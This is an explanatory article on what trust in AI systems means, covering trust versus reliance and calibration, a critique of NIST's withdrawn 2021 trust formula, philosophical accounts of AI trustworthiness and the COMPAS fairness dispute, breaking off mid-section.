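# What trust in AI systems rests on, and whether it requires understanding their decisions

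## What trust in an AI system means

Trust in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person's willingness to depend on it when its errors could harm them. AI systems now help people make medical diagnoses, score applicants for credit and decide who gets bail or parole. The doctors, loan officers and judges who use these systems cannot check every output, and often nobody can fully follow how a system produced one. Users still have to decide how much to depend on the system.

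Two ideas about trust in AI systems recur in official guidelines and in research. One is that trust results from several properties of the system, usually accuracy, robustness, fairness, transparency and verification. The other is that people can trust a decision only if they understand why the system made it, even when they disagree with the result. The second idea has driven much of the work on "explainable AI", methods that supply a reason along with an output. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), who surveyed that work in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, found that many studies rest on the assumption that explanations will increase trust, but that experiments testing this give mixed results. Part of the difficulty is that researchers have used "trust" for a feeling about a machine, for the act of following its advice and for a quality of the machine itself, and a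 finding about one of these may not apply to the others.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Many definitions of trust in machines derive from a paper about trust within companies, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995). It defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor them. On this definition, trust arises only where there is risk. It also requires more than predictability. Staff may know that their boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, but this leads them to hide bad news rather than trust the boss with it. Behaviour doesn't reliably show whether one person trusts another. In this model, people take a risk when their trust exceeds the danger they see, so a supervisor may trust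 an employee quite a lot and still not hand over the biggest account. An employee may also cooperate with a colleague they distrust because a manager would punish any betrayal.

Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Mayer and colleagues drew three components of it from the earlier literature. Ability is skill in the particular domain, benevolence is a wish to do good to the person trusting, and integrity is adherence to principles which that person accepts. Someone can have some of these without the others. For example, a mentor who is skilled and honest but has no attachment to a junior colleague might use what they hear about the colleague's mistake for the company's benefit. Because ability is specific to a task, asking whether someone trusts a person makes little sense without saying what they trust the person to do.

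Machines do not fit this scheme well. The 1995 definition covers only parties who seem to act by their own will, so a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain without trusting it. Lee and See (2004), in a review called *Trust in automation*, extended the idea to autopilots, plant controllers and similar equipment, arguing that people respond to technology socially. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does, and it also depends on workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching the automation on. Lee and See replaced the three human qualities with performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). Purpose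 is the loosest match, because it replaces benevolence and a program has no goodwill towards anyone. Whatever stands in for benevolence must be a quality of the people who design the system and decide where to use it.

*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) gives some idea of how far attitude and behaviour can diverge. In its experiment, 298 people judged whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out, with a suggestion from a simulated AI, and then filled in a questionnaire about trust. The correlation between their trust scores and how often they agreed with the AI was only 0.25, so reported trust accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in agreement. Some of that agreement was presumably coincidence, since a user who already holds the AI's opinion will agree with it without trusting it. The consequences were also imagined, so it is doubtful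 that participants trusted the AI in the full sense, by the definitions above. The result is best treated as a reason not to use either measure as a substitute for the other.

Trust can also be too high or too low for a given system. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground, while paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See call the match between trust and capability calibration. They also define resolution as how finely trust distinguishes greater capability from lesser, and specificity as how closely trust tracks particular functions and moments. For single decisions, calibrated trust is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong. The corresponding behaviour, called appropriate reliance, is following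 advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) use the usual terms over-reliance for accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance for rejecting correct advice.

### When trust is deserved

A person's trust may match a system's quality by luck. To deal with this, *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) proposed that trust in AI is always trust that the system will keep a "contract", a stated behavior such as classifying scans correctly or not discriminating by race. A person trusts the system with a contract if they believe it can keep the contract and accept the risk that it may not. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can actually keep it.

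In their terms, trust is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The test is whether the trust could fall in response if the system became worse at keeping the contract. Suppose a user trusts a diagnostic program because its screen looks polished. Good programs often have polished screens, since a large budget pays for both, but making the predictions worse would change neither the screen nor the user's trust. That trust is unwarranted even if the program is excellent. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) notes that trust can be at the appropriate level without being warranted.

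Jacovi and colleagues describe two routes to warranted trust, which they compare to the ways a doctor can earn trust, either by citing respectable studies or through a long record of correct diagnoses. Likewise, a person may trust an AI system because its reasoning resembles what they consider good reasoning in the field (intrinsic trust), or because it has done well in tests and in use (extrinsic trust). If this account is right, warranted trust does not always require understanding a system's decisions, because a good track record can be enough. But the test cases must resemble the cases in which people will later depend on the system.

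Many philosophers would say that this still falls short of trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, most regard trust as a kind of reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase. Annette Baier located the difference in how people react to failure. An alarm clock that breaks disappoints its owner, but only a person can betray someone. Philosophers disagree about what the extra factor is. Candidates include goodwill, an interest in keeping up the relationship and moral commitment, while some accounts drop the extra factor and hold that to trust is just to judge the risk of relying low. On a view like Baier's, a loan officer merely relies on a credit-scoring program and trusts, if anyone, the people who built it. Jacovi and colleagues partly agree, since they confine their account to AI to which the user attributes intent and suggest that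 trust in other automation amounts to reliance. The dispute matters less for measuring whether people follow good advice than for deciding who has let them down when the advice is bad.

### Five properties

Jacovi and colleagues read the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI as a list of contracts worth asking for, and the properties named at the start can be read the same way. Accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct on a stated task and population, and an accuracy figure means little without both. Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when inputs, places or conditions change. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data but badly on samples with features that were rare in that data.

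Fairness means treating groups equally by a stated measure. Measures include equal error rates and equal shares of favourable outputs, and no system can satisfy them all. Transparency means that information is available about how a system was built, how it works and how well it performs. Verification means checking, by proof or test, that a system or output meets a stated requirement. A test can establish this only if its labels are correct, its cases still resemble real ones, and a good score implies that the system can keep the contract in question.

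Accuracy, robustness and fairness describe how an AI system behaves, whereas transparency depends on what its owners release, and verification is work that people do more or less carefully. A highly accurate system is trustworthy in that respect, but people outside the company have no grounds for trusting it if they have no way of knowing that it is accurate.

### Explanations, and who wants them

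Publishing information about a system, explaining one of its outputs, and getting a person to understand that output are three different things. A bank might publish the error rates of its credit-scoring model without telling any applicant why their score was low. Even if it told an applicant which three facts lowered their score most, the applicant might still not understand why those facts should count.

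Jacovi and colleagues argue that an explanation produces intrinsic trust only if the person understands the system's true reasoning and that reasoning matches what they already consider good reasoning on the subject. A small decision tree reaches its answer through a short series of simple questions, so a layperson could follow every branch of one that diagnoses a rare disease and still not know whether the branches make medical sense. An explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it sounds plausible but misstates what produced the output, in which case a person can understand it fully and still learn nothing about the system.

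At their best, explanations help people decide when to rely on a model, which is more useful than reassuring them. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that is right only half the time, no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model is right more often about some groups of applicants than others, a loan officer can better judge when to follow it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

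Both the loan officer and the applicant may want reasons for a score. The officer, as the user of the advice, stands to lose if an approved applicant defaults, and needs to know whether to follow this particular score. The applicant, whom the decision affects, risks a refusal or a higher interest rate on a loan they deserve. They are more likely to ask whether the bank treated them properly and whether they can dispute or change anything. Jacovi and colleagues say the applicant can be described as trusting the system only if they have a choice about dealing with it. An applicant with no other lender has to bear the system's errors without having agreed to, and an explanation may satisfy or infuriate them without changing how much they depend on the system.

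A developer or auditor wants a system's reasons in order to find faults, and can look for faults without being at risk from the system's decisions. The auditor's verdict may then give other people grounds for trust, even though they never see the reasons. A technical account that serves the auditor well could be useless to the applicant, so the claim that a system is "explainable", like the claim that someone trusts it, is incomplete unless it specifies the person and the purpose.

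### One user and 100 cases

Even for a single user, whether explanations "work" depends on what one measures. In a hypothetical case, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts or overrides each answer, first without explanations and then, on a comparable set of questions, with them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 80 | 60 (75%) | 72 (90%) |
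| Wrong answers accepted, of 20 | 10 (50%) | 14 (70%) |
| All answers accepted, of 100 | 70 | 86 |
| Appropriate reliance, of 100 | 70 | 78 |
| Gap between the two acceptance rates | 25 points | 20 points |

The user now follows the system in 86 cases, up from 70. If a trust questionnaire showed a similar rise, anyone hoping that explanations would build trust could report success. Appropriate reliance, which is the number of right answers accepted plus the number of wrong answers overridden, also rises, from 60 + 10 = 70 to 72 + 6 = 78. Because the questions are yes-or-no, this is also the number of cases the user gets right. But the user now accepts 70 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 50, and has become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 20.

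Comparing overall reliance with overall accuracy would hide this. When a system is right 80 per cent of the time, accepting 70 per cent of its answers is ten points too few, and accepting 86 per cent is six points too many. The overall match has therefore improved, even though calibration on individual cases has got worse.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) offers a formal way to separate how often people follow an AI's recommendation from how well they tell situations apart. Simple arithmetic can make a similar separation here. Someone who accepted 70 answers at random would rely appropriately in 62 cases on average, and someone who accepted 86 at random would do so in 71.6. The user beats the first by 8 cases and the second by only 6.4. Following the system more often therefore added 9.6 cases of appropriate reliance, and poorer discrimination removed 1.6.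 Following it more often was likely to help because the system is right four times in five. A user who accepted all 100 answers without looking would score 80, which is higher than this user scored with or without explanations.

Studies differ in which of these numbers they collect. Past research often measures reliance on good and bad outputs separately, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), but some researchers ask only whether the person and the AI together decide more accurately than the person alone. A study that measured only accuracy would show the rise from 70 to 78 but miss the extra wrong answers accepted.

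Whether the explanations helped depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With explanations, the user rejected 12 fewer right answers but accepted 4 more wrong ones. The decisions were therefore better without explanations if accepting a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

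## NIST's attempt to add up trust from nine properties

In March 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and technical standards, published a draft report with a formula for how much a person will trust an AI system. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021) starts with nine properties that engineers already considered necessary in a trustworthy system. It proposes that users weigh each property by how much it matters to them and add up the results. NIST withdrew the draft on 4 January 2023 without giving a reason in its notice. The formula was never official policy, and Stanton and Jensen called it illustrative. It is still useful because it states the idea that trust results from several properties precisely enough to try out with numbers.

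### The formula

Stanton and Jensen start with two factors, one for the person and one for the system:

trust = user trust potential × perceived system trustworthiness

User trust potential is a person's general readiness to trust AI, which may depend on personality, culture, age, technical skill and experience with other AI systems. Someone whose potential is 0 distrusts every AI system they meet. Perceived system trustworthiness is how trustworthy one system seems to one user in one setting, and it is also a product:

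perceived system trustworthiness = user experience × perceived technical trustworthiness

User experience is a single score for usability, which combines such things as speed, errors and satisfaction. Perceived technical trustworthiness is a sum over the nine properties, which are accuracy, reliability, resiliency, objectivity, security, explainability, safety, accountability and privacy:

perceived technical trustworthiness = sum of (pertinence × sufficiency)

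Pertinence is how much a property matters in the setting. In the draft's examples the user rates it from 1 to 10, and the formula divides each rating by the total of all nine, so that the weights add up to 1. Sufficiency is how good the property's measured value is, given the danger:

sufficiency = measured value ÷ risk

Risk is also rated from 1 to 10. Every quantity except the ratings should end up between 0 and 1. Stanton and Jensen treat the final figure as the likelihood that the user will trust the system, but warn readers not to take it as a literal probability.

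The formula predicts how much people will trust a system, which may differ from how much they should. If a redesign doubled a diagnostic program's usability score from 0.4 to 0.8, the predicted trust would also double, although the diagnoses would be no better. People may well behave this way, but Jacovi and colleagues call such trust unwarranted.

The formula also treats risk oddly. Mayer and colleagues, on whom Stanton and Jensen draw, kept trust and risk apart, but the draft makes risk part of trustworthiness. A doctor might have the same opinion of a program in a routine clinic and in intensive care, but want more certainty before using it in intensive care. Under the formula, she would count as finding the program less trustworthy there.

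### The doctor and the student

The draft has two worked examples. In one, a doctor uses a system that diagnoses patients in a critical care unit, where the risk is 10. In the other, a student uses a system that recommends music on a college campus, where the risk is 2. Stanton and Jensen invented the ratings and the measured values.

| Property | Doctor's rating | Medical system's value | Student's rating | Music system's value |
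|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 90% | 9 | 90% |
| Reliability | 9 | 95% | 9 | 95% |
| Resiliency | 9 | 85% | 9 | 85% |
| Objectivity | 3 | 100% | 3 | 0% |
| Security | 3 | 99% | 3 | 30% |
| Explainability | 10 | 75% | 2 | 2% |
| Safety | 10 | 85% | 2 | 5% |
| Accountability | 10 | 0% | 2 | 0% |
| Privacy | 2 | 80% | 5 | 0% |

Stanton and Jensen calculate only what accuracy contributes, which is 0.011 for the doctor and 0.092 for the student. They describe the doctor as 56 and risk-averse and the student as 26 and adventurous, but they give neither user a number for trust potential, and they give no usability scores. Without these numbers, readers can calculate the sum over the nine properties but not trust itself.

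The doctor's ratings total 65. Multiplying each rating by the system's value for that property and adding up the results gives 47.87. Dividing this by 65 gives a weighted average of 0.736, and dividing that by the risk of 10 gives 0.074. For the student, the same steps give a weighted average of 25.34 ÷ 44 = 0.576, and dividing that by the risk of 2 gives 0.288.

The draft contains arithmetic errors. It gives the doctor's weight for accuracy, 9/65, as 0.1238 instead of 0.138, and the weights for objectivity and security, 3/65 each, as 0.07 instead of 0.046. These errors hardly matter, since the printed weights would produce a total of 0.073 rather than 0.074.

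Dividing by risk matters far more. The risk is the same for all nine properties, so it divides the whole sum, and a system with 100 per cent on everything would score 0.1 in the critical care unit and 0.5 on the campus. The music system therefore appears nearly four times as trustworthy as the medical one, even though it scores zero on three properties and 5 per cent or less on two more. Without the division by risk, the medical system comes out ahead, and it would still beat the music system's 0.288 in any setting with a risk below about 2.6. On the draft's interpretation of the scores, even the most trusting doctor possible, using a flawless and perfectly usable system in critical care, would have only a 10 per cent likelihood of trusting it, although doctors in such units rely on ventilators and blood tests all day.

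A threshold would express the same concern about danger without this effect. Suppose the doctor requires a weighted average of at least 0.95 before using a system in critical care, while the student requires only 0.5. The medical system, which scores 0.736, then fails, and the music system, which scores 0.576, passes. Using a threshold is also closer to the model of Mayer and colleagues, in which a person compares trust with risk before acting.

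Another weakness is that good scores on other properties can make up for a lack of accountability. The doctor gives accountability the highest possible rating, and the medical system scores 0 per cent on it. Raising that score to 100 per cent would lift the total only from 0.074 to 0.089, because accountability carries 10/65, or 15 per cent, of the weight. A system with no accountability and perfect scores on the other eight properties would get 0.085, slightly more than the present system would get with an accountability score of 70 per cent.

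Normalising the ratings adds to the problem. The doctor and the student both rate accuracy 9 out of 10, but it carries 14 per cent of the weight for the doctor and 20 per cent for the student, because the doctor cares about more properties. Stanton and Jensen say that sharing weight does not make a property less important. But in their formula, a failure in any one property lowers the trust score less for a demanding user than for someone who cares about little else.

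It is also unclear what 0 per cent accountability measures. Stanton and Jensen explain the doctor's rating by saying that she has to take full responsibility. Perhaps the zero means that neither the manufacturer nor the hospital would answer for a wrong diagnosis. If so, it describes a contract or a policy and could not have come from testing the software. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI*, reviewed 183 publications on six common requirements and found that technical ones such as robustness may have established metrics, whereas human-centred ones often need judgements about ethics, law and culture. NIST's current guidance allows for this, since *Measure* calls for organisations to document the characteristics that they will not or cannot measure, but a formula that adds up nine numbers makes no provision for a missing one.

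### What "emergent" could mean

If trustworthiness results from several properties, it might be called emergent, meaning that it belongs to the whole system rather than to any single property. Different rules for combining the properties give very different results for the same system. The table below applies four rules to the draft's numbers, leaving out risk.

| Rule | Medical system | Medical system with 100% accountability | Music system |
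|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.736 | 0.890 | 0.576 |
| All nine values multiplied | 0 | 0.367 | 0 |
| Lowest of the nine values | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Lowest value among properties rated 9 or 10 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Under the draft's rule, a weighted average, the medical system rates as fairly good with room for improvement. Each property adds a fixed amount regardless of the others, so the total is emergent only in the sense that any sum is.

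A weakest-link rule takes the lowest value. It gives the medical system zero, which fits the doctor's view that accountability matters as much as anything. But it also gives the music system zero, partly because that system lacks accountability, which the student rates only 2 out of 10 for importance. Multiplying the values also gives both systems zero, and each added property with a value below 1 lowers the score further. Even with full accountability, the medical system would score only 0.367, although none of its values would be below 0.75.

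The weakest-link rule seems to work better if it covers only the properties that the user considers vital. The medical system then fails, and the music system gets 0.85. But someone has to decide which failures are disqualifying, because the ratings alone do not determine this. If "vital" meant a rating of 5 or more, the music system would fail too, because the student rates privacy 5 and the system scores 0 per cent on it.

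One property can also change the value of another. Suppose the medical system is 98 per cent accurate on common conditions, which make up four-fifths of cases, and 58 per cent accurate on rare ones, giving 90 per cent overall. If the hospital publishes this breakdown, the doctor can rely on the system for common conditions and order more tests when she suspects a rare one. Without the breakdown, the 90 per cent is much less useful to her. Adding separate amounts for transparency and accuracy would miss this effect. Accountability could work in a similar way. If nobody is responsible for checking whether accuracy has fallen since the last test, the system's zero for accountability is also a reason to doubt the 90 per cent.

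On this last view, "emergent" is the right word, because the value of each property depends on the others. But the nine scores are then not enough to judge the medical system. One would also need to know how its accuracy varies across patients, who sees that information and who can act on it.

### The American and European lists

Three weeks after withdrawing the draft, NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) describes seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and contains no formula. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set out seven requirements that only roughly match NIST's characteristics.

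| 2021 draft | NIST framework | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability | Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safety | Safe | Technical robustness and safety |
| Security, resiliency | Secure and resilient | Technical robustness and safety |
| Explainability | Explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability; transparency |
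| Privacy | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Objectivity (the nearest match) | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| – | – | Human agency and oversight |
| – | – | Societal and environmental well-being |

The European list is broader. Under it, people should be able to oversee a system and make informed decisions, and the system should benefit society, future generations and other living beings. A program could meet every item on the American list and still fail one of these, for example by using a lot of energy for a trivial purpose.

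Any total would also depend on how the list groups its items. Accuracy, reliability, safety, security and resilience together would make up five-ninths of an equally weighted score on the draft's list, three-sevenths on NIST's later list and one-seventh on the European one. The same system could get three different scores purely because the committees had divided the subject differently. A weakest-link rule avoids this, because the lowest value stays the lowest however one groups the rest.

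Neither list comes with a rule for combining its characteristics, though NIST's chapter contains elements of several. It describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", and it treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition and the base for the rest. It also tells organisations to balance the characteristics according to context, notes that they rarely all apply, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Balancing can be consistent with the weakest-link idea, because an organisation could give up some of a strong characteristic to improve the weakest one.

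NIST also recognises that the characteristics affect one another. When data are sparse, for instance, privacy techniques can reduce accuracy, which can then affect fairness. Measures of fairness may also conflict with one another. Accountability requires transparency, and although a transparent system may be inaccurate or unfair, it is hard to tell whether an opaque one is. NIST says that analysis can show how large a trade-off is, but that choosing between the two sides depends on the values at stake.

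The European guidelines are closer to a set of conditions, since a system should meet all seven requirements to be considered trustworthy. The expert group placed three broader components above these, that AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and each is "necessary but not sufficient", according to the text reproduced on The IT Law Wiki. The draft's medical system would presumably fail on accountability, which for the expert group includes auditing and a way for people to obtain redress. In July 2020 the group turned its requirements into a self-assessment checklist for developers and users of AI. An organisation can discover from such a checklist that nobody has considered redress, but it also has an interest in giving itself a good result.

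### NIST's revision and its newer tests

NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice accompanying NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed the revised framework among work still to come. In April it issued a plan for supplementary guidance on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which is also announced on the framework page. In August 2026 NIST's website still carried the 2023 text. The agency has not said whether "fair, with harmful bias managed" will remain one of the seven characteristics.

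Meanwhile, NIST has put much of its effort into testing. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a NIST draft open for comment from August to October, describes a four-stage method for an organisation to design its own assessment. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The organisation starts from its objectives, then assembles a set of "events" and tools that produce data on what it wants to measure. A hospital and a music company would therefore design different assessments, whereas under the 2021 draft they would give different weights to the same nine properties.

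NIST's other projects address narrower questions. A draft guide to benchmark tests of language models, open for comment until the end of March 2026, is meant to make results valid and reproducible. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices for this are "only beginning to emerge". The agency has also published work on statistical models for evaluations and on monitoring AI systems after release. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that in July the agency launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. If such tests succeed, they will provide better numbers for accuracy or security, but better measurement will not settle how much each number should count towards trust.

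Since late September 2026, the NIST programme responsible for much of this work has called its subject "super intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", and NIST is changing its wording to comply. The programme's stated aims still include measuring trustworthiness.

### Why a property belongs on a list

When a government adds or removes items on a list of trustworthy properties, it is hard to say whether the list is better or worse without knowing why the items were there. The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp raise this objection to such lists in general. They argue that a list might correctly sort every familiar system into trustworthy and untrustworthy without explaining why explainability belongs on it and some other property does not. Someone who met an unfamiliar system would then not know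 whether the list applied. In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence*, Purves, Sturm and Madock similarly object that those who propose such criteria have not explained why meeting them makes a system worthy of trust.

Simion and Kelp also object that lists of criteria do not separate trustworthiness from reliability. Meeting many of the usual criteria may show only that people can rely on a system. Philosophers have proposed factors that distinguish trust from reliance, but some of these, such as goodwill, require a mind, which an AI system may not have.

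On their alternative account, a person is trustworthy in some task to the extent that they have a strong disposition to do what they are obliged to do, and an AI system gets its obligations from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from history. A heart has the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so, which benefited the animals that had them, and this benefit helps explain why hearts still exist. Likewise, a knife has the function of cutting because earlier knives cut things and people went on making them. When the designer's intentions conflict with the historical function, the historical function takes priority.

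Simion and Kelp illustrate this with a cancer-diagnosis system whose designers left out the ability to recognise the simplest tumours. The system works exactly as they intended, but people have reason to call it untrustworthy. Diagnostic systems exist because they find tumours, so this one has an obligation to find them, whatever its design. The account therefore separates trustworthiness from reliability, since a system may be highly reliable at doing what its designers planned and still fail at what it is supposed to do.

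On Simion and Kelp's account, a property belongs on the list if the system needs it to do what it is for. They think a credit-scoring system probably has an obligation to be explainable, because people refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their score. A diagnostic system, in their view, may not owe patients an explanation, because a layperson could understand little of a complicated diagnosis. The doctor in the NIST draft would disagree, since Stanton and Jensen justify her rating of 10 for explainability by saying that she will have to explain the system's decision to the patient. Knowing that the system's function is to find disease doesn't settle this dispute, because the two sides differ over whether its job includes helping a doctor talk to patients.

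Accountability is a harder test for Simion and Kelp's account. The medical system might detect disease superbly while nobody will answer for its mistakes. If its function is only to diagnose, it meets its obligations and is trustworthy, so the account leaves out the doctor's strongest concern. Simion and Kelp could reply that diagnostic systems survive only where hospitals can correct and compensate for errors, so accountability helps them to function. But accountability would then be more a condition of the hospital than a disposition of the software. *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), a reply to their account, explicitly argues that trustworthy AI requires both reliable technology and trustworthy people and institutions around it.

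The account also has trouble with other kinds of system. Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts that it works elegantly for cancer diagnosis, where the system's function is to represent something correctly. But he doubts that it extends easily to AI with other kinds of function, and worries that it would count too many such systems as untrustworthy. The account might also be too generous. A music service may keep its recommendation program because the program holds listeners' attention for longer than they would like. If that explains why the program has survived, holding attention is its historical function, and the account would count it as trustworthy in that respect for doing something its users have reason to resent. To avoid this, the account would have to specify whose benefit counts.

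A new kind of system has no history, so its obligations can come only from its designers' intentions. The first diagnostic system ever built could therefore have been designed to omit tumours without breaching any obligation, which weakens the example of the missing tumours. General-purpose chatbots raise a related difficulty, since people use them for tasks their builders never had in mind. Simion and Kelp do allow the context to determine which obligations matter when someone calls a system trustworthy, but those obligations must already exist, and for a new use there may be none.

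Purves and colleagues place trustworthiness in the institution around the software. On their account, a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both. This gives transparency a clear role as a source of evidence. It also rules out knives and other simple tools, which have functions and so could presumably be trustworthy on Simion and Kelp's account. But Purves and colleagues limit their account to systems that help decide whether a person qualifies for a benefit or harm, such as a loan or a prison sentence, so a music recommender is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy.

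### Why design is not enough

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (Tate, 2021), a paper for a US defence research institute, appeared a month after the NIST draft. It says it is simply wrong to talk of "building in" trust, as officials and executives often do, as if developers could install it like any other feature. Tate defines a system as trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and dependably avoids doing undesirable things when people use it correctly, and that the people meant to work with it will dependably use it correctly.

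The requirement about users means that designers cannot build trust into a system. Tate's example is a self-driving car that needs its driver to take over suddenly after hours of boredom. People are very bad at monitoring a machine when they have nothing else to do, so the car cannot be trustworthy even if its software does everything the designers intended. Similarly, some AI systems for reading medical images improved doctors' detection of cancer in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in ordinary practice. None of the nine properties in the NIST draft directly covers this problem. Usability is the closest, but people can find a program pleasant and quick to use and still rely on it in the wrong cases.

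Trust also depends on what other people know. Tate compares machine learning today to the early days of civil engineering, when it was often easier to build a bridge than to know how much weight it could carry. Regulators face the same problem when deciding whether to permit a system's use. Different people need different evidence. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. This was irrelevant to regulators, though it might well have reassured passengers.

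Tate agrees that design matters and that developers should anticipate how people will work with a system. Some of the problems that arise from how people work with it can't be fixed after release. But Tate argues that design and testing are not enough unless someone also trains the users, watches how they behave and presents the evidence to those who must decide.

Tate recommends replacing general talk of trust with an "assurance case", a set of explicit arguments, with evidence, that a system is good enough for a stated use. Engineers already make such cases for safety and cybersecurity. Each case specifies who needs convincing, of what, and how confident they must be. In Tate's view, explanations and transparency are useful when they help people rely on the system appropriately or give them more confidence in one of the case's claims.

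The hospital using the medical system in the NIST draft might need evidence that the system's 90 per cent accuracy holds for its own patients, while the doctor needs to know which diagnoses to double-check. Both might ask who would be accountable for a missed diagnosis. The draft's figures imply that nobody would, and the system's 95 per cent score for reliability doesn't address that question.

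## The COMPAS risk score and conflicts between properties

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a computer program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Judges, parole boards and probation officers in several American states use its scores. Northpointe, now called Equivant, developed the program in 1998, and by 2018 it had scored more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). A weighted sum of properties, like the one in the withdrawn NIST draft, requires a single number for fairness, but people who measured the fairness of COMPAS got two, one that made it look fair and one that made it look unfair.

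ProPublica's *Machine Bias* reported in 2016 that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials answer from records. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* gives two examples: whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail, and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. The program uses the answers to calculate separate scores from 1 to 10 for the risk of any new crime and the risk of violent crime. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Northpointe told ProPublica roughly what went into the formula but kept the calculation secret.

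### The dispute of 2016

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, obtained the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Officials there used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters matched the scores with court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years, and counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. In the table, "flagged" means a score of 5 or more, and "reoffended" means a new arrest.

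| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend | 1,795 | 1,488 |
| Of these, flagged | 805 (45%) | 349 (23%) |
| Reoffended | 1,901 | 966 |
| Of these, not flagged | 532 (28%) | 461 (48%) |
| All flagged | 2,174 | 854 |
| Of these, reoffended | 1,369 (63%) | 505 (59%) |

ProPublica focused on the program's mistakes. The program had flagged 45 per cent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, nearly twice the figure for white defendants. Among defendants who did reoffend, it gave low scores to 48 per cent of those who were white, a larger share than for Black defendants.

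Northpointe replied that the test was unbiased because a flag was about equally informative for both groups: 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants and 59 per cent of flagged white defendants went on to reoffend. It also said that the error rates were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice, and that they naturally differ when an unbiased rule is applied to groups with different distributions of scores. Other critics of ProPublica checked calibration, which here means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) confirmed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated, although 35 per cent of Black defendants with low scores reoffended, compared with 29 per cent of white defendants with low scores.

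Both sides used the same records but disagreed about which percentages mattered. A judge knows a defendant's score but not whether they will reoffend, and so wants to know how often people with that score do. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know how likely the program is to flag them anyway. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective and still biased from the defendant's.

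*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36 to 45 per cent. Correcting it changes the share of flagged people who reoffended, which was Northpointe's evidence, but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica had emphasised. The racial gap in those error rates also remains if only high scores count as flags, as some critics thought they should. On that definition, the program wrongly flagged 16 per cent of Black defendants who did not reoffend and 5 per cent of white ones.

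### Why one score cannot satisfy both sides

Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people. In each group, 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60 per cent of those who reoffend. The groups differ only in that 50 people reoffend in Group A and 30 in Group B.

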